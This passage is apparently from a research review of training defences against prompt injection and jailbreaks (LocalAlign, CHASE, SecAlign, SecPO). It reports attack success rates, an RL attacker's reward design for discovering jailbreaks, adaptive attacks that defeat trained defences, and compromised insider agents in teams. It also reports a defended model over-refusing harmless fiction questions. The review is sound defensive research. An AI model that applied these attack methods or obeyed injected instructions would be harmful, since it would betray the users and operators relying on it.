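Meta-SecAlign did much worse on the first two data sets than on examples like those in its training, where the best hand-written attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time. LocalAlign closed most of that gap, in large part because of its new training examples. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with the usual unrelated injections, the attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 0.0% to 21.5%.

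The direct evidence that near-right answers are harder to resist is weaker. Over 6,133 examples, the correlation between an answer's probability and its distance from the correct answer was −0.22, so distance accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

Gong and colleagues describe the abilities of models trained with LocalAlign as comparable to those of the originals, but Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Meta-SecAlign had already lowered it to 50.2%, so LocalAlign's new examples added little to the drop.

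Gong and colleagues also tested attacks that put false information into the documents without any instruction to follow. These succeeded in 60.0% of cases with no defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. Training the model to ignore planted commands did little to protect it from false information, even though LocalAlign also trains it to reject plausible wrong answers. An agent with this training would probably still accept an insider's false sales figures.

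### Jailbreaks discovered by reinforcement learning

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, studied transfer between families of jailbreak. They trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would answer them, but gave it no examples of jailbreaks to copy. It had to discover what worked from its score:

$$R = S \times I$$

$S$ measures how specific and convincing the victim's answer is and drops to 0 if the victim refuses. $I$ measures how well the answer serves the original request. Multiplying them keeps the attacker from scoring well by turning the request into a harmless question. A perfect answer to such a question has an $S$ of 1 but an $I$ of 0, so the product is 0, while a rewrite with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.2. Averaging would have ranked the harmless question higher, at 0.5 against 0.45.

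Markasserithodi and colleagues then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on them from 0% to 48%. To make the refusals more reliable, they collected the model's best ones, added written refusals where it had produced none, and ran supervised fine-tuning on these and on helpful replies to ordinary requests.

The tests used five other families of attack and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. For comparison, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with prompts from PAIR, a method in which one model keeps revising a jailbreak based on the victim's replies. This training lowered the average score by only 28.6%. The resulting model resisted PAIR well but did much worse against the families that least resembled PAIR.

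This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks affects transfer, because nothing else in the training changed. Like the AdvEvo-MARL result, it doesn't show that the attacker has to learn, since a fixed set of attacks from several families might have worked just as well.

The average also combines very different results. The score fell by about half or more for three families, but for PAIR it fell only from 0.67 to 0.51. On one of the two data sets, the trained model refused 11% of PAIR's requests, no more than before training, and the score fell only because its answers were less useful to the attacker. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the score rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.10.

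Markasserithodi and colleagues reused finished PAIR prompts from a public benchmark, and none worked on the trained model. But when PAIR could adapt its prompts to that model's own refusals, most of its attempts got an answer.

The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused 55.6% of 250 safe prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones. It refused 92% of harmless questions about games and stories. The attacker had often used fictional settings, so the defender seems to have learned to associate fiction with attacks, much as other trained models react to suspicious words. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that two more rounds of attack and defence brought the average reduction in harmfulness to 76.0%, but a developer would also want to know how much those rounds impaired the model in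 ordinary use.

### SecAlign against a stronger attack

In SecAlign's own tests, the strongest automated attack succeeded in 8% of cases against Llama-3-8B and 1% against Mistral-7B. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of trained model, obtained from SecAlign's developers, with an attack that makes fuller use of the model's weights. This attack succeeded in 57% of cases against Llama and 75% against Mistral.

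The defence had not changed. The earlier attack was not good enough to find weaknesses that were already there, which is a general problem with testing defences. Tests can prove that a successful attack exists, but a low success rate may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for one.

Pandya and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who has the model's weights and can see everything else the model will read. They acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. A company that never releases its trained model is safer from this attack. But anyone can download trained models for several defences, including LocalAlign, and practise attacks on them.

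The attacks also worked more often when Pandya and colleagues allowed longer attack text. This matters for agents because a web page or PDF can hold a long injection that no person reads.

### A better reference for training

Chen, Peng and colleagues found in *SecPO* (October 2026) that adaptive attacks defeat Meta-SecAlign too. *SecPO* attributes the failure to the loss function and to weak training attacks. Chen also led the work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, so he is reporting the failure of his own earlier method.

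The frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison often follows instructions injected into a text. DPO therefore keeps the trained model close to one that behaves badly on these inputs.

An ideal model would ignore every injection and otherwise answer just as the original model does. Nobody has such a model, but its behaviour on the training examples is easy to work out. If $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the text without the injection and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the text with it, then

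$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The trainer has both versions of the text, having added the injection in the first place. SecPO therefore shows the frozen copy the clean version. Let $g(x)$ be a model's log-probability of the good reply to text $x$ minus its log-probability of the bad one, written $g_\theta$ for the model in training and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy. The two losses are then:

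$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - g_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{inj}}))\big)$$

$$\text{SecPO:}\quad -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - g_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}}))\big)$$

In the omelette example, suppose $g_{\text{ref}}$ is −20 when the frozen copy reads the question about yoga and 100 when it doesn't. Training has so far raised $g_\theta$ to 30 with the injection present.

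For DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5. The remaining push is $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007, so DPO has almost stopped learning from this example. For SecPO, the value is 0.1 × (30 − 100) = −7 and the push is $\sigma(7)$, or 0.999. SecPO keeps training at nearly full strength until the model prefers the recipe about as clearly as it would without the injection.

On Llama-3.1-8B with the same data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad replies to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

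### Training on attacks found by search

Chen and colleagues combined the new loss with adversarial training. For each example, a commercial model wrote eight injections, another model scored how well each worked on the current version of Llama, and the first used the scores to write eight more. After 30 rounds, they trained Llama on the best of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

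Earlier researchers had avoided this kind of training because it required too much computation. Gong and colleagues estimated that generating attacks from the model's weights would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, about 6,400 times as much as their ordinary training. The search in SecPO takes much less computation because it needs only the model's replies and can work on many examples at once.

For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had found against Llama. Strictly speaking, this was not adversarial training for Qwen, because the search for attacks never used Qwen or a close version of it. The results are therefore more encouraging for companies that can't afford their own search.

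### What the 78.8% measures

These are the attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B. In the tests with more than one attempt, a case counted as a success if any attempt worked:

| Test | Attempts | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search | up to 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Single requests, adaptive search | up to 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
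| Single requests, PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Professional and everyday agent tasks (DTaP), fixed attacks | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The 78.8% is therefore the result for Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe, not for an undefended model or one trained with SecPO. Chen and colleagues call this measure ASR@800. It is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, not the share of all attempts that succeeded.

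In a test on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in 65 against the undefended model, 63 after Meta-SecAlign and seven after SecPO. Meta-SecAlign protected only two more cases than no defense, although it had looked like a near-complete solution against the fixed attack.

SecPO's result is far better, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. SecPO's adversarial training lowered the success rates of adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, and its replacement of the DPO loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed. When not under attack, Qwen completed 90.7% of its AgentDojo tasks, up from 89.7%.

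Resistance also carried over to some harder injections. In 481 DTaP cases, the injection was close in meaning to the user's task, as when the user wanted a diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible wrong one. Attacks succeeded in 55.1% of these cases after Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% after SecPO. In another 123 cases, the agent encountered injections in more than one place, and the rates were 33.3% and 3.3%. A group of insiders might repeat injections in this way, although here they came through a single agent's tools.

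Some of the adaptive tests were closer to the training than others. Two of the search methods differed from the one used in training but similarly used a model to rewrite injections based on their results. PISmith was less similar, and SecPO resisted it even better, but PISmith had only ten attempts per case. The attacker in the main tests also couldn't use the model's weights, so those tests don't show how SecPO would do against an attacker like the one that defeated SecAlign.

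Like the earlier methods, SecPO needs someone to mark which text is untrusted, so messages between agents remain a problem.

### How hard each defence was tested

For each trained defence, the table lists the hardest of the four tests the defence has faced and the result. Percentages are attack success rates unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Trained on | Tested on | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
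| StruQ | Unrelated injections | Hand-written, model-written and optimised injections | Adaptive | 56% to 58% in its own tests |
| SecAlign | Unrelated injections, with bad replies to avoid | Hand-written and optimised injections | Adaptive | 57% to 75% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Unrelated injections in varied positions | Fixed and adaptive injections | Adaptive | 78.8% within 800 attempts |
| LocalAlign | Injections with nearly right answers | New data sets and a learned attacker | Adaptive | 25.5% |
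| SecPO | Injections found by search | New data sets, searches and a learned attacker | Adaptive | 8.8% within 800 attempts |
| Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning | Whole runs with injected tool results | AgentDojo and a learned attacker | Adaptive | 17.0% |
| CHASE | Jailbreaks from a learning attacker | Five other families of jailbreak | Adaptive | Harm score of 0.51 against PAIR, down from 0.67 |
| Sha and colleagues' sandbox | Malicious users only, in one version | Malicious tool results | New point of entry | 51.4%, up from 12.4% |
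| Ju and colleagues' debate training | One learned insider | The same insider and P-RL | New family | 68.1% accuracy against P-RL |
| UDPO | Debates, with rewards for stability and agreement | Agents with errors in their reasoning | New family | 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K with one compromised agent |
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | Right and wrong arguments | Arguments in new dialogues | New wording | Kept 80.4% of correct answers |
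| Evo-MARL | Evolving attack prompts | Public collections of attacks | New wording | 48% on HarmBench for the smaller team |
| AdvEvo-MARL | Jailbreaks from learning attackers | Fixed prompts in requests and messages | New wording | 0% to 6.7% through requests on AIME for the larger team |
| Joint training by Chen, Wang and colleagues | 380 harmful prompts | Public collections of harmful requests | New wording | About 25% on HarmBench |

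The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking. SecPO's 8.8% comes from a much harder test than AdvEvo-MARL's 0%, and the attackers had different goals, victims and numbers of attempts. Even the three tests that gave 57%, 75% and 78.8% used different models and different access to them.

Two of the entries for teams may overstate how well resistance carries over. AdvEvo-MARL's attackers learned by rewriting known jailbreaks, and its tests used 300 attack prompts from public collections. If training also started from some of those prompts, or from close variants, the low rates partly reflect familiarity with the attacks. The same caution applies to Evo-MARL's evolving pool. AdvEvo-MARL was also tested in three topologies, but a test shows transfer only if the team wasn't trained in that topology.

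P-RL counts as a new family only loosely, since it resembles the insider that Ju and colleagues used in training.

### Adaptive attacks on a whole team

Every result for adaptive attacks in the table comes from testing a model or agent on its own. Pan and colleagues, Ju and colleagues, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test their trained teams of agents against an attacker that had already practised on them.

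The single-agent results can't simply stand in for the missing ones, because a team may be easier or harder to attack. An injection that has to travel from the reader to the sender must survive two rewrites, and the attacker may not see where it failed. On the other hand, a team gives the attacker more places to start. Suppose each of three agents reads its own outside documents and can do serious harm alone, and that an attacker has an 8.8% chance of fooling each one within 800 attempts. If those chances are independent, the attacker fools at least one of them with probability

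$$1 - 0.912^3 \approx 0.24$$

An insider is in a better position still, because it can watch how its colleagues react and adjust its next message without arousing suspicion.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether resistance carries over to new attacks. PISmith learns from the replies of a single victim, and Ju and colleagues' insider learns from debates. Either could be trained against a team that has completed defence training and, for comparison, given the same number of attempts against a team without that training. The results would be most useful if they included the contagion rate as well as the attack success rate. An attack that often fools the reader agent but never the sender agent has still revealed a weakness, which connecting the agents differently could expose.
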